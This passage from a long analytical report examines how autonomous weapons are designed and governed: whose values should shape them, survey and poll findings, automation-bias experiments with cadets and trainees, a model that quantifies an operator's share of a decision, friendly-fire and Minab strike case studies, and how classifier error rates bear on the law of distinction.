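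The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the decision a significant achievement but accepted that people could view it less favourably. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Both views have some merit. The group of experts was previously told to formulate elements of an instrument, and states have now agreed to work on the accord itself. But they have not decided whether it will be a protocol that binds the states that ratify it or a non-binding political declaration, and they will need consensus again to adopt it.

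States that want a treaty sooner could negotiate one outside the convention, as states did with landmines. No single government could then veto the text, but Russia and the United States could decline to join.

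## Whose values should count

While states negotiate, engineers who design for values still need a source for those values. Umbrello took them from the laws of armed conflict and, in the early papers, mainly from military stakeholders. Other researchers have asked people, and their findings depended heavily on whom they asked and how.

### Dutch defence staff and online workers

For *Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum (2019) ran the same experiment on two groups. The first was 239 people at the Dutch Ministry of Defence (149 military and 90 civilian staff), 227 of them men. The second was 294 civilians from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

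Each respondent read one of three versions of a scenario in which an armed drone flies over a supply convoy near Mosul, Iraq. The drone detects a car approaching at high speed from behind a mountain range, carrying four people with weapon-shaped objects, and identifies the driver as a known insurgent. It attacks and kills all four, along with five children who were playing near the road. People operate the drone in one version, and it is autonomous in the other two, one of which adds that the drone weighs the pros and cons before it decides. Respondents then rated nine statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree).

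| Mean score | Ministry, human-operated | Ministry, autonomous | Online workers, human-operated | Online workers, autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drone's actions respect human dignity | 36 | 24–28 | 29 | 31 |
| The drone's actions worry me | 53 | 67–72 | 58 | 66–70 |
| The drone is to blame | 23 | 15–18 | 29 | 49–50 |

Both groups worried more about the autonomous drone. Only the ministry staff thought it respected dignity less, and they also trusted it less (30 against 41), which is surprising if you expect defence staff to be more enthusiastic about it. The two groups' blame scores went in opposite directions, perhaps because some ministry staff took "the drone" to include its crew and saw no sense in blaming a machine.

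It's less clear how an engineer should use these numbers. Verdiesen and colleagues chose the nine items beforehand from the literature, interviews and a short exploratory survey, and they concede that anxiety is an emotion, not a moral value. Respondents were also reacting to an attack that had just killed five children, so their answers show how they felt about that drone but give little indication of which properties they would want in a better one.

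One critic objects that a soldier who has served abroad may recognise the speeding car in the story at once and remember the danger, while for most civilians the scene is remote. The critic assumes that the civilians were Dutch, but they were recruited through Mechanical Turk, so the two groups may differ in nationality as well as military experience. The objection weakens comparisons between soldiers and civilians, which the researchers say they cannot make directly. It matters less for comparisons within each group, because everyone read the same story apart from the description of the drone. However, the story is told from the convoy's point of view, and a version told from the children's village might have produced different scores from both groups.

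### Experts who ranked their options twice

Two of the three researchers later used discussion rather than a questionnaire alone. For a 2022 study, they invited 33 specialists from the military, government, research, industry and campaign groups. Fourteen agreed to join one of two online panels, and 12 gave usable answers.

In their scenario, an autonomous weapon is protecting soldiers as they clear bombs from a road when it detects movement behind a rock 300 metres away. The experts listed an advantage and a disadvantage of each possible response and ranked the responses from most to least acceptable. They then discussed which values each response promoted or threatened, and ranked them again.

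| Response | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the soldiers and do nothing more | 1 | 1 |
| Recognise weapons aimed at the soldiers and ask permission to attack | 2 | 2 |
| Identify the people by their faces as enemies, with 99 per cent confidence, and ask permission to attack | 3 | 3 |
| Recognise the weapons and attack | 4 | 5 |
| Identify the people by their faces, with 99 per cent confidence, and attack | 5 | 4 |
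| None of these is acceptable | 6 | 6 |

The study concludes that discussing values changes what people find acceptable, but the evidence for this is weak. Two neighbouring options swapped places in the ranking, and most participants said they had not changed their order, or had not meant to. The study had 12 participants and no comparison group that ranked the options twice without a discussion in between, so the swap could easily be due to chance.

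The stable part of the ranking is more informative. In all three top responses a person decides whether to attack, so the experts preferred the weapon when it was not acting as an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition. Military participants thought the 99 per cent figure made the system more reliable, while an expert in computer vision thought it too uncertain. A design team that consulted only one of them would have arrived at a requirement that depended on which one it chose.

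The researchers supplied a list of 16 values, including proportionality, privacy and trust, that specialists had drawn up for an autonomous weapon. When the researchers asked what was missing, participants named necessity, precaution and distinction, which is the rule against attacking civilians.

### Designing a weapon on a budget

In *Value Sensitive Design meets Participatory Value Evaluation for autonomous systems in Defence*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Spruit and colleagues (2023) wanted Australians to make trade-offs, because people can say that human control is important without giving anything up for it. In participatory value evaluation, people take the place of a decision-maker. They see a set of options with costs and consequences, spend a limited budget on the ones they want, and explain their choices in writing. Researchers developed the method for public policy, and the Dutch government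 has used it to consult citizens on COVID-19 measures.

The team first held an anonymous online session with engineers, lawyers, ethicists and campaign groups. The participants expressed a general concern for the environment and for geopolitical and economic stability. They also proposed the two systems for the survey, a submarine that clears mines and an aerial drone that drops bombs, with features to match the values they had named.

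From March to May 2023, 1,980 Australians completed the survey, and the researchers weighted the responses by age, gender and education. When asked directly, 54 per cent supported autonomous systems that can select and attack targets and 33 per cent did not. Respondents then designed the two systems, with a budget that covered about a quarter of the available options.

The basic submarine detonated a mine by itself if it was 99 per cent certain it had found one. Participants could use four sliders to buy more human involvement, better sonar, more parts from Australia and its allies, or more batteries. On human involvement, 31 per cent left the submarine fully autonomous, and 61 per cent moved the slider one step, so that it had to ask permission when it was less than 99 per cent certain. Only 6 per cent wanted it to always ask, and 1 per cent also wanted hourly monitoring. Participants raised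 human involvement less often than any other value.

The drone had a record of hitting the intended target in 98 per cent of cases, and participants could buy any of seven extra features within their budget. Forty per cent bought video recording of the bombings, 39 per cent an emergency communication system, 32 per cent a spare battery, 28 per cent human-assisted decision making, 18 per cent an attachment for spreading seeds and 10 per cent a mode for flying in swarms.

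The researchers then used latent class cluster analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into groups whose choices follow a similar pattern.

| System | Share of participants | Pattern of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine | 69% | Some of everything, with local parts and sonar slightly ahead |
| Submarine | 15% | Mainly batteries, and almost no extra human control |
| Submarine | 8% | Human control well ahead of everything else |
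| Submarine | 9% | No changes, possibly from technical trouble or lack of interest |
| Drone | 58% | Never human-assisted decisions; often batteries, video or a geographical limit |
| Drone | 23% | Always emergency communication; 44% also chose human-assisted decisions |
| Drone | 19% | Nearly always human-assisted decisions, then video |

These groups do not closely match people's answers when asked directly whether they supported autonomous systems. In the drone group that nearly always accepted trade-offs to have humans make the decisions, 45 per cent had said they supported such systems. People who had said they opposed them later designed them with widely varying amounts of human control.

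The written answers help explain this. Many participants wanted a machine that did its job and returned, and thought good sensors and batteries would prevent accidents better than a person would. Others didn't trust the technology to decide what to bomb. Several argued that a mistake deep underwater would probably hurt nobody, whereas a drone carries bombs over places where people live. Self-reliance also mattered a great deal in a country far from its allies.

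The 28 per cent result is neither a rejection of human control nor a strong endorsement of it, so the study does not show that the public cares less about it than diplomats do. If all seven drone features had cost the same and people had picked blindly with a budget for a quarter of them, each feature would have been picked about 25 per cent of the time. The result also depends on the prices and on the other features on offer. The 98 per cent figure strongly influenced the choices too, and someone who knew that such a record gets worse in civilian traffic might have spent the money differently.

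The answers also showed that a designer drawing up a values hierarchy cannot tell which value people have in mind from the features they choose. The researchers had offered video recording as a way to serve accountability, but many participants chose it to check that the drone had hit the right target or to improve the next version. The researchers had also treated human control as a value in itself, whereas participants wanted it as a way to catch errors. The intended value affects the engineering, because a recording meant for accountability must reach an investigator whom the armed force does not control, while one meant for improving the software need only reach the manufacturer.

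An Australian government defence research centre funded the study, but the study is still the most useful of the three for a designer because it is the only one in which choosing one value meant giving up another.

### What the polls find

Most polls ask only whether people approve of autonomous weapons. The best known are by Ipsos for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of...* (2019) reports the most support in India (50 per cent) and Israel (41 per cent), and the most opposition in Turkey (78 per cent). Human Rights Watch (2021), a co-founder of the campaign, reported on a later Ipsos poll of nearly 19,000 people in 28 countries, though the samples represented the general population in only 18 of them.

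Three newer polls cover the United States. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports one by Gallup. The other two, ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), date from the weeks of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

| Survey | Question | In favour | Against |
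|---|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch, 28 countries, 2020 | Using lethal autonomous weapons | 21% | 62% |
| Australian study, 2023 | Autonomous systems that can select and attack targets | 54% | 33% |
| Gallup in Axios, US, 2025 | Developing AI-enabled weapons for military conflicts | 39% | 48% |
| ITIF, US, February 2026 | Deploying AI-controlled weapons | 21% | 49% would research them but not deploy them |
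| Americans for Responsible Innovation, US, March 2026 | Letting AI weapons decide alone when to take a human life in war | 29% | 57% |

The Australian result stands out, but the reason is unclear. The question did not mention killing, it appeared alongside questions about defence spending and about a son or daughter joining the forces, and Russia had invaded Ukraine a year earlier. Any of these could have raised support. Opinions also depend on circumstances. In the Gallup poll, Americans became more favourable once they imagined another country developing such weapons. Views on requiring human approval are more consistent. In the March 2026 poll, 73 per cent supported requiring a human operator to approve lethal force and 12 per cent opposed it.

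Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) report the newest international survey in *Beyond Killer Robots*. They asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Taiwan, Finland and the United States, about six military uses of AI, ranging from analysing satellite images to a system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention". The last had the least support in every country.

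Across all six uses, though, the best predictor of support was whether respondents thought AI benefits society in general, followed by how hawkish they were. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions mattered mainly for the fully autonomous system. People who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of its military use, contrary to what Jungherr and colleagues expected, possibly because they thought their country could not do without it. A designer who follows public opinion on targeting software may therefore be following, in part, people's views of AI in general.

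### The public, soldiers or the people under attack

The case for asking the public is that a democracy's armed forces use violence on its citizens' behalf and with their money. Those who invoke the Martens clause also treat public opinion as evidence of what public conscience demands. But most people know little about targeting, and a pollster can shift their answers by changing a few words. These problems are more a reason to ask better questions, as the Australian study did, than to ignore the public.

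Soldiers know what a sensor image looks like at night and what happens when a radio link fails. They may die if the weapon holds fire too often, and they may face trial if it fires at the wrong people. But they also have an interest in their own protection, and they disagree with one another, as interviews with ten German officers about "Innere Führung" showed.

The people under attack have the most to lose. A higher confidence threshold for firing shifts danger from families in civilian trucks to the soldiers the drone is protecting, while taxpayers at home bear neither risk. A survey of soldiers, or of the public that sent them, leaves out the civilians who could be hit.

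No study described here sampled people who live where these weapons would be used. The 2019 survey sampled north-western Europe and the United States, and the 2023 survey sampled Australia. Jungherr and colleagues point out that the nine countries in their study include no public in an active conflict zone, such as Ukraine's. This is partly because survey companies keep panels in rich, peaceful countries. Also, when engineers set a threshold, nobody may know where the weapon will be used ten years later. If a government does know, asking the residents would reveal its plans, and people living under an enemy government could be in danger if they answered.

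Designers could do more to learn what civilians in war zones value, for example by interviewing refugees and survivors of earlier air campaigns, or doctors and aid workers who have treated the wounded. They should not assume they know what these people would say. Some civilians might prefer an accurate autonomous drone to the artillery that would otherwise shell their town, and Ukrainians may want autonomous weapons to defend them even if those weapons fly over their homes. Designers have also left out enemy soldiers, who are well placed to explain how frightened people try to surrender.

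### What secrecy does to participation

Even a team that found the right people would struggle to tell them what they were judging, because armed forces classify the performance of their weapons and manufacturers keep it from competitors. Researchers therefore use hypothetical systems with invented figures, such as a drone that hits the right target 98 per cent of the time. They can also talk to each group separately so that no classified information passes between them, but then soldiers and civilians don't have to respond to each other's views.

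Secrecy matters most at the end of the process, when designers using value sensitive design are expected to return to stakeholders with a prototype and ask whether it does what they wanted. If the prototype is secret, participants can state a preference for human control but cannot find out whether the operator gets a real decision or only two seconds to veto. None of the three value studies got as far as a prototype. Military procurement makes returning to stakeholders harder still, because it takes years and the person who ran the first interviews may have changed jobs.

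A state could give security clearance to a few outsiders, such as members of a parliamentary committee or specialists in civilian harm, and let them see the thresholds and test results. They could check whether the design matched what people had asked for, but the public would have to trust their findings. The state would also have chosen these outsiders, and they would still include nobody from the places where the weapon might be used.

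### What a majority cannot decide

Relying on the law alone avoids many of these problems. The laws of armed conflict protect civilians whatever their nationality, including those whom no survey reaches, and no vote can remove that protection. In the Australian drone task, 58 per cent of participants belonged to a group that never paid for human-assisted decisions. But if an attacker could feasibly verify targets only by having a person look at them, Article 57 would require that check, and a commander who skipped it could not defend the attack by citing the survey. This would be true even if all the participants had belonged to that group, or if they had all been soldiers. A budget is a poor model for this duty because it lets people give up a safeguard to get a battery.

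The law leaves much undecided, however, including the confidence threshold and how much a state should spend on better sensors. Two lawful designs can expose different people to very different risks.

The law should therefore rule out some designs first, and the argument about whose values count should concern those that remain. The public has a good claim to decide how much to spend and whether to forgo a lawful weapon, and soldiers have a good claim to be heard on how much extra risk they will carry. Neither group can consent for foreign civilians when a choice shifts danger onto them, so a design team that cannot ask those civilians has reason to choose the more protective threshold and to record how it expects this to disadvantage its own side.

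## Whether human supervisors can do what the frameworks ask

Even a weapon with a protective firing threshold will sometimes pick the wrong target, and the oversight frameworks rely on people to catch the mistake. A manual override helps only if an operator notices that something is wrong, knows the system well enough to doubt it, and has time to act. The same conditions apply to an operator who approves each target.

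Researchers have mostly tested these abilities with software that advises people, so their results apply most directly to operators who choose or approve targets. Operators who have to interrupt an attack probably have a harder job, because the attack goes ahead if they do nothing.

### Bad advice about aircraft

Automation bias can make people act on a machine's wrong advice, or overlook a danger because the machine gave no warning. The opposite failing, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for both in a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries.

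Respondents learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds, they identified ten more aircraft. They had 7 or 10 seconds for each, and part of the image was hidden. In most rounds, an adviser then suggested an answer, and respondents could change theirs. The adviser was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and was either extensively tested or still in testing. Its suggestion was right or wrong at random.

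People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But some of the advice was right, so these percentages measure how much people relied on the AI, not how often it misled them.

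In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured the errors directly. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | West Point cadets | Comparable civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
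| Estimated chance of following wrong AI advice in the easier rounds | 8% | 18% |

When practising, the civilians did little better than guessing, so many of them had a good reason to take advice. However, the gap remained when Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI. They cannot show that military training caused the gap, because the civilians came from nine countries and answered in 2022, while the cadets were volunteers from one American academy who answered in 2025. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

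The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-judged trust. But the experiment's "tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the untested one, so the cadets were trusting a claim about testing. Trusting such claims is sensible in an army with honest test records, but it would make misleading records more dangerous.

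Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make aversion a much bigger problem than bias. This figure is probably too high. The number of trials roughly matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the count seems to include trials in which people had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

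The design may also understate automation bias. Respondents gave their own answer before they saw the machine's, whereas an operator working through a list of suggested targets sees the machine's answer first. The machine's advice was also wrong half the time, and Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If so, operators could supervise a more reliable weapon less well, because they would rarely see it fail.

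Civilian studies suggest that effort and motivation affect how well people catch an AI system's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if correcting it took extra effort. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts doing tasks from their own field, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result. The results with experts are encouraging for trained operators, as long as they have the time to work as carefully as those experts did.

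### A rifle, a camera and a label

Vision AI is software that detects objects in a video image and labels them. In 2024, an Australian team tested whether these labels change decisions to shoot among trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*).

Each participant played a gunner who controls a weapon remotely to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. The gunner could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Participants watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which an actor appeared and produced an object. They either clicked a mouse to shoot or let the clip run out. In half the clips the object was a rifle or a camera, and in the other half it was a gun or a phone. The clips had a correct label, an incorrect label or no label, and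 the labels imitated the output of real software.

The labels had no significant effect on the decisions of the 54 trainees in the first round. The team suspected that the trainees could see the objects too well to need labels, so it darkened and blurred the clips for a second round with 27 other trainees. The labels still had no significant effect.

What the actor was holding mattered much more, at least in the clips with the rifle and the camera.

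| | Clear clips | Blurred clips |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions that were correct | 78% | 69% |
| Estimated chance of a correct decision when the actor held a rifle | 94% | 87% |
| Estimated chance of a correct decision when the actor held a camera | 32% | 20% |

The estimates for the rifle and the camera are for an actor in military clothing with an incorrect label. Participants should have held fire when the actor held the camera, but an estimated two-thirds or so would have shot in the clear clips, and about four-fifths in the blurred ones. The researchers attribute this to the camera's unusual shape. Their statistical model estimated one average effect of labels across both objects, so it cannot show whether a correct label helped with the camera in particular.

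Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues also see a tendency to hesitate before shooting, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. For the clear clips, they report 96 per cent correct decisions for holding fire and 69 per cent for shooting. These figures fit the rest of the data better if they mean that 96 per cent of decisions to hold fire were correct, but only 69 per cent of decisions to shoot. On that reading, nearly a third of the decisions to shoot were against somebody with a camera or a phone.

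Participants were usually confident even when they were wrong. They were more confident about the blurred clips, although they made more mistakes on them. An operator who feels sure is unlikely to look for a reason to stop.

The result may not carry over to combat. Participants had 20 seconds, and many felt no urgency. They usually had one person to watch and were not tired. Half the labels they saw were wrong, and many said they stopped trusting the software after its first mistake. A system that was right 98 times out of 100 would give them much less reason to distrust it. The second round was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. Participants seemed to rely more on labels when they could see less. With the blurred clips, 38 per cent of responses rated correct labels as helpful, compared with 29 per cent with the clear ones.

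The experiments therefore provide little evidence that labels either prevent or cause mistakes in simple scenes. They do not establish how labels affect an operator who has three seconds to judge a grey shape on a thermal image.

### Keeping track of a robot out of sight

In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, studied soldiers working with robots on a mission designed to be risky and rushed. Eight soldiers walked on a treadmill through a virtual town after an explosion in a block of flats, searching for victims with the help of unarmed, dog-shaped robots.

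Several soldiers said control over the robots was important, but not if it meant approving many of the robots' actions. They also felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing. The trial gathered opinions on an early design and had no comparison group, so it does not show how many errors soldiers catch under pressure. But it does reveal a practical conflict in the frameworks, because each additional approval gives the operator another chance to stop a mistake while taking attention away from everything else the operator has to watch.

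### A person's share in the decision

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, two engineers at Tel Aviv University, have tried to quantify how much a supervisor contributes. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), they measure "causal responsibility", a person's actual influence on the outcome. This differs from legal responsibility, since a court may hold an operator liable for an outcome the operator barely influenced.

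Suppose a machine classifies each object as a target or not a target, and an operator then decides whether to attack. If *Y* is the machine's classification and *Z* is whether the attack happens, the operator's share is

Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. *H*(*Z*) is how uncertain an observer would be about whether an attack will happen, and *H*(*Z* | *Y*) is how uncertain the observer would still be after learning the machine's classification. Any uncertainty that remains must come from the operator. A score of 0 means the machine's classification completely determines the outcome, and a score of 1 means it has no influence.

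Suppose the machine classifies 1,000 vehicles, calling 500 of them targets, and the operator overrules it on five vehicles in each group. Attacks and non-attacks are then equally common, so *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. The remaining uncertainty is

*H*(*Z* | *Y*) = −0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.08

The operator's share is therefore about 0.08. Different rates of overruling, again split evenly between the two groups, give these scores:

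| Share of classifications the operator overrules | Resp(*Z*) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1 |

This operator is fully "in the loop" because no attack happens without their decision. But they score near zero because anyone who knows the machine's classification can predict that decision almost perfectly.

Even a diligent operator can get a low score, because a rational person defers to a machine that detects targets much better than they do. Douer and Meyer assume a perfectly rational operator who knows how good the machine is, and compare how well the two can tell targets from other objects. In their example, the operator's share falls below 20 per cent when the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and is close to zero when it is more than three times as sensitive. The scores can also be the same whether the operator has to approve an attack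 or can only stop it, because the model ignores time. In combat, that difference may matter a great deal to an operator with three seconds to decide.

Value sensitive design may leave operators with less influence over individual attacks if designers learn the operators' values and build them into the weapon. In Douer and Meyer's model, operators rely less on a machine whose designers weighed mistakes very differently from the way the operators do. In one example, a large difference of this kind raises the operator's share from less than 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent.

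Douer and Meyer conclude that demands to keep a human in the loop can be misleading and futile. This goes further than their measure supports, because the score measures how much an operator changes the outcome, not whether the changes are good. If the machine had been wrong about exactly the ten vehicles on which the operator overruled it, the operator would have prevented every mistake and still scored 0.08, whereas an operator who ignored the machine and tossed a coin for each vehicle would score 1. A score near zero is a reason to check whether the operator ever catches an error, which designers can do by including known errors in a trial.

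### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

The best-documented failures of supervision in a weapon with automated functions occurred during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003, a US Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew of two. On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. In both cases, the system had misclassified a friendly aircraft as an enemy missile.

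Machines and people both failed in the Patriot accidents. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to faults in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the system for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones. An error in an automated decision aid started the chain of events, and the habit of defaulting to automated settings contributed to it. British investigators found that the crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide and had learned to react quickly and trust the system.

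A minute is far longer than the five seconds that Americans for Responsible Innovation would guarantee, but it did not help a crew that believed a missile was approaching and had little reason to doubt the classification. The frameworks therefore have to address what an operator could find out in the available time, as well as how much time there is.

Training operators to doubt the machine might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have saved the Iranian airliner that the USS *Vincennes* shot down in 1988. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this output under extreme stress.

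### Checking targets in recent wars

Recent evidence mostly concerns software that helps staff choose targets, rather than autonomous weapons. It is relevant because many frameworks rely on the same staff to check an autonomous weapon's mission. The Pentagon's main system is Maven, which combines intelligence from many sources and suggests targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people using Maven before 2026 performed about as well as a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 staff in the Iraq war. In the war against Iran that began in February 2026, Maven reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

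On the first day of that war, a missile hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports more than 170 deaths, most of them students. The New York Times (2026) reported a military investigation's preliminary findings that the United States was responsible and may have used outdated targeting data. Reuters (2026) also cited two sources for the use of outdated data, while the Pentagon said it was still investigating.

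Unnamed sources disagree about why nobody caught the error. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, sources blame people, not AI. According to the article, reviewers with old information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite images with older ones, which would have shown them new walls and a separate entrance. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources allege that the targeting software warned staff to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored the warnings for "expediency".

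Human approval did not protect the school, whether or not the CNN sources are right. If they are right, the machine detected a problem and people did not act on it. If they are wrong, the reviewers approved the target without making the comparison that would have exposed the mistake. Human Rights Watch considers the use of outdated intelligence a failure to take all feasible precautions.

The best-known claim about review times concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza to identify suspected fighters. Early reports alleged that officers had only seconds to review each suggested target. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by *The Washington Post*, think this was probably wrong, and that the outcomes reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. Because the claim is still disputed, it is weak evidence about how people supervise machines. A low confidence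 threshold would also be a different failure from rushed review, since even a careful reviewer has to apply the standard commanders set.

The evidence on whether these systems reduce civilian harm is also incomplete. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the casualty-monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early use of Maven in Somalia reduced harm. Civilian deaths there rose after Maven was introduced, but *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, Bureau of AI's summary of the investigation, notes that changes in US policy contributed. The increase therefore does not show that Maven caused deaths or that its users supervised it badly.

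### Training, better interfaces and earlier control

Supporters of human oversight can reply that these are problems with particular crews, screens and procedures, and that armed forces can fix them. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) study accidents involving cars, airliners and air defences, and argue that training, design and organisational processes can all reduce automation bias.

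The study of West Point cadets gives some experimental support for training, but nobody was randomly assigned to receive it. An army could test the effect of training by teaching half of a group of operators to look for the machine's typical errors, then showing everyone the same targets, including some the machine has misidentified. Testers would also have to count the correct suggestions each half rejected, or they might mistake general distrust for good judgement.

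Researchers have tested interface design more directly, as Cummings and Guerlain did with their paper mock-ups. The experiment with 2,784 participants suggests that correcting the machine should take no more effort than agreeing with it. Many military interfaces could probably meet that requirement cheaply. Kahn and colleagues also cite research in which the most effective designs made users check the output independently, while explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust. This is another reason to test Umbrello's required explanations on real operators.

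Fewer alerts and approvals could reduce the workload that the Dutch soldiers complained about. Van Diggelen and colleagues made this a requirement for their next design but did not test it in their trial. Designers would have to decide beforehand which alerts are unimportant, and they could remove one that turns out to matter. The alleged warnings at Minab, for example, would have looked routine until the missile hit the school.

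Moving control to the planning stage avoids the three-second decision. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making as many moral decisions as possible beforehand and leaving only last-minute adjustments to the operator. They acknowledge that planners have more time to think but less accurate information about the situation. The experiments with cadets and trainee officers did not compare planners with operators, so they do not show which group catches more errors.

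Minab shows that old intelligence can mislead a planner just as a wrong label can mislead an operator. But staff planning a strike on a particular building can at least order a new satellite image before launch, which they cannot do for a target that a drone finds only after launch.

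## What meeting the requirements proves about compliance with the law

When a drone finds its targets only after launch, its commander has to rely on what engineers and testers established beforehand. Suppose they required its classifier to recognise 98 per cent of military vehicles, and it passed. Several other conditions must also hold before this result shows that an attack will be lawful. Conditions on the road must resemble those in the test, and the vehicles the classifier labels as military must be military objectives. Civilian vehicles must be few enough for the remaining errors to be tolerable. The commander must also have taken feasible precautions and judged the expected harm proportionate, which no classifier test measures.

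### From the test range to the road

A classifier that passes testing in one place may fail in another. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do badly on images of Russia or Germany because the landscapes differ. Its confidence scores could stay high, so an operator might get no warning.

A system can also give the right answer for a bad reason. Devitt describes a soldier in a tank who is aiming at a military building when her data feed shows civilians walking past it. An enemy has tampered with the feed to stop her firing, but by coincidence there really are civilians there. Anyone who compared the feed with the street would record a correct identification. Devitt applies a condition from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who asks whether the soldier's belief would have changed if the facts had been different. Testers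 could do the same by removing only the civilians from a scene and checking whether the output changes.

### One classifier in three places

As in the earlier example of troop carriers and trucks, the share of mistakes among flagged vehicles depends on the traffic. For a classifier that catches 98 per cent of lawful targets and wrongly flags 2 per cent of civilian vehicles, the results are:

| Lawful targets among 1,000 vehicles | Lawful targets flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Civilian share of flagged vehicles |
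|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 490 | 10 | 2% |
| 20 | About 20 | About 20 | 50% |
| 1 | About 1 | About 20 | 95% |

A fixed accuracy requirement cannot ensure distinction in every setting. A weapon that met it would still be wrong about nearly every vehicle it flagged on a quiet civilian road.

Designers could instead start from the result they want. If at most one flagged vehicle in ten may be civilian, the classifier must wrongly flag no more than about 0.22 per cent of civilian vehicles where 20 vehicles in 1,000 are lawful targets, and about 0.011 per cent where only one in 1,000 is. The lower limit is very hard to verify. If a classifier makes no mistakes on *n* different civilian vehicles, testers can be about 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below 3/*n*. They would therefore need it to make no errors on about 27,500 civilian vehicles, and repeated pictures of the same vehicle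 would not count as different vehicles.

A second sensor could help. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, and the weapon fired only when both sensors agreed, the civilian share in the middle row would fall from 50 to 2 per cent. But the mistakes may not be independent, because a bulldozer can sound like a tank and also give off a similar amount of heat.

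### Whether expected mistakes break the rule

Wood (2026) argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that it can be lawful to use a weapon that is expected to mistake civilians for targets, because the rule of distinction mainly governs attacks rather than weapons. In Wood's example, an enemy command centre in a city usually has five to ten civilians inside, such as cleaners and secretaries, and up to 20 civilian deaths would be proportionate. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons would kill the soldiers and probably three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol.

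Wood argues that the commander directs either weapon at the same military objective, and that the drone does less harm. The duty to minimise civilian harm could then even require the commander to use the drone.

This argument is good when somebody has already identified a building as a military objective. It is weaker when a drone is searching a road and the classifier's flag may be the only evidence that a vehicle is military. If half the flags are wrong, it is hard to see how the commander has taken feasible steps to verify the targets.

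Even in the command centre, the drone shoots the cleaner because it misidentifies her as a soldier, whereas the bomb kills her because she is near the soldiers. Wood replies that a drone is not an agent, so the only attack is the commander's attack on the building. If so, the commander is also responsible for the checks that a soldier in the corridor would have made, and knows in advance that the drone will get some of them wrong.

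Wood also cites the "Rendulic rule", from a war crimes trial after the Second World War, under which courts judge commanders by the information reasonably available to them at the time. A measured error rate is such information, so a commander who has read that half the flagged vehicles on a road will be civilian cannot later claim not to have known. Meeting a design requirement can therefore help to enforce the law even when it does not make an attack lawful.

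### What a weapons review decides

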